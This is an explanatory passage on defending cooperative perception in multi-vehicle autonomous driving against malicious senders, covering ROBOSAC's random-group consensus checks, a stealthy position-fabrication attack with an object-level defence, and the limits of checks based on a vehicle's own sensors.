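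Other defences try to find a group of senders that can be trusted. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), ROBOSAC picks random groups of other vehicles and compares what the vehicle detects with their help to what it detects alone. A large disagreement suggests that the group contains an attacker. If one of five other vehicles is malicious, a random pair is free of attackers 60% of the time, so the vehicle should find a safe pair quickly. If three of the five are malicious, the chance falls to 10%, and the vehicle may have to make a driving decision before it finds a safe pair.

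*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) presents an attack that changes the reported positions of objects while avoiding anomaly detection. The attacker watches the traffic, predicts how it will develop and plans a series of false messages that leads the victim into unsafe driving. The paper also proposes a defence that checks individual objects, because a change to one object may be too small to stand out in the whole scene.

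Defences that rely on a vehicle's own sensors work best for checking reports about things the vehicle can already see, but it needs other vehicles' reports most for what is hidden from it. If only one other car can see behind a lorry, no other vehicle can check that car's report.
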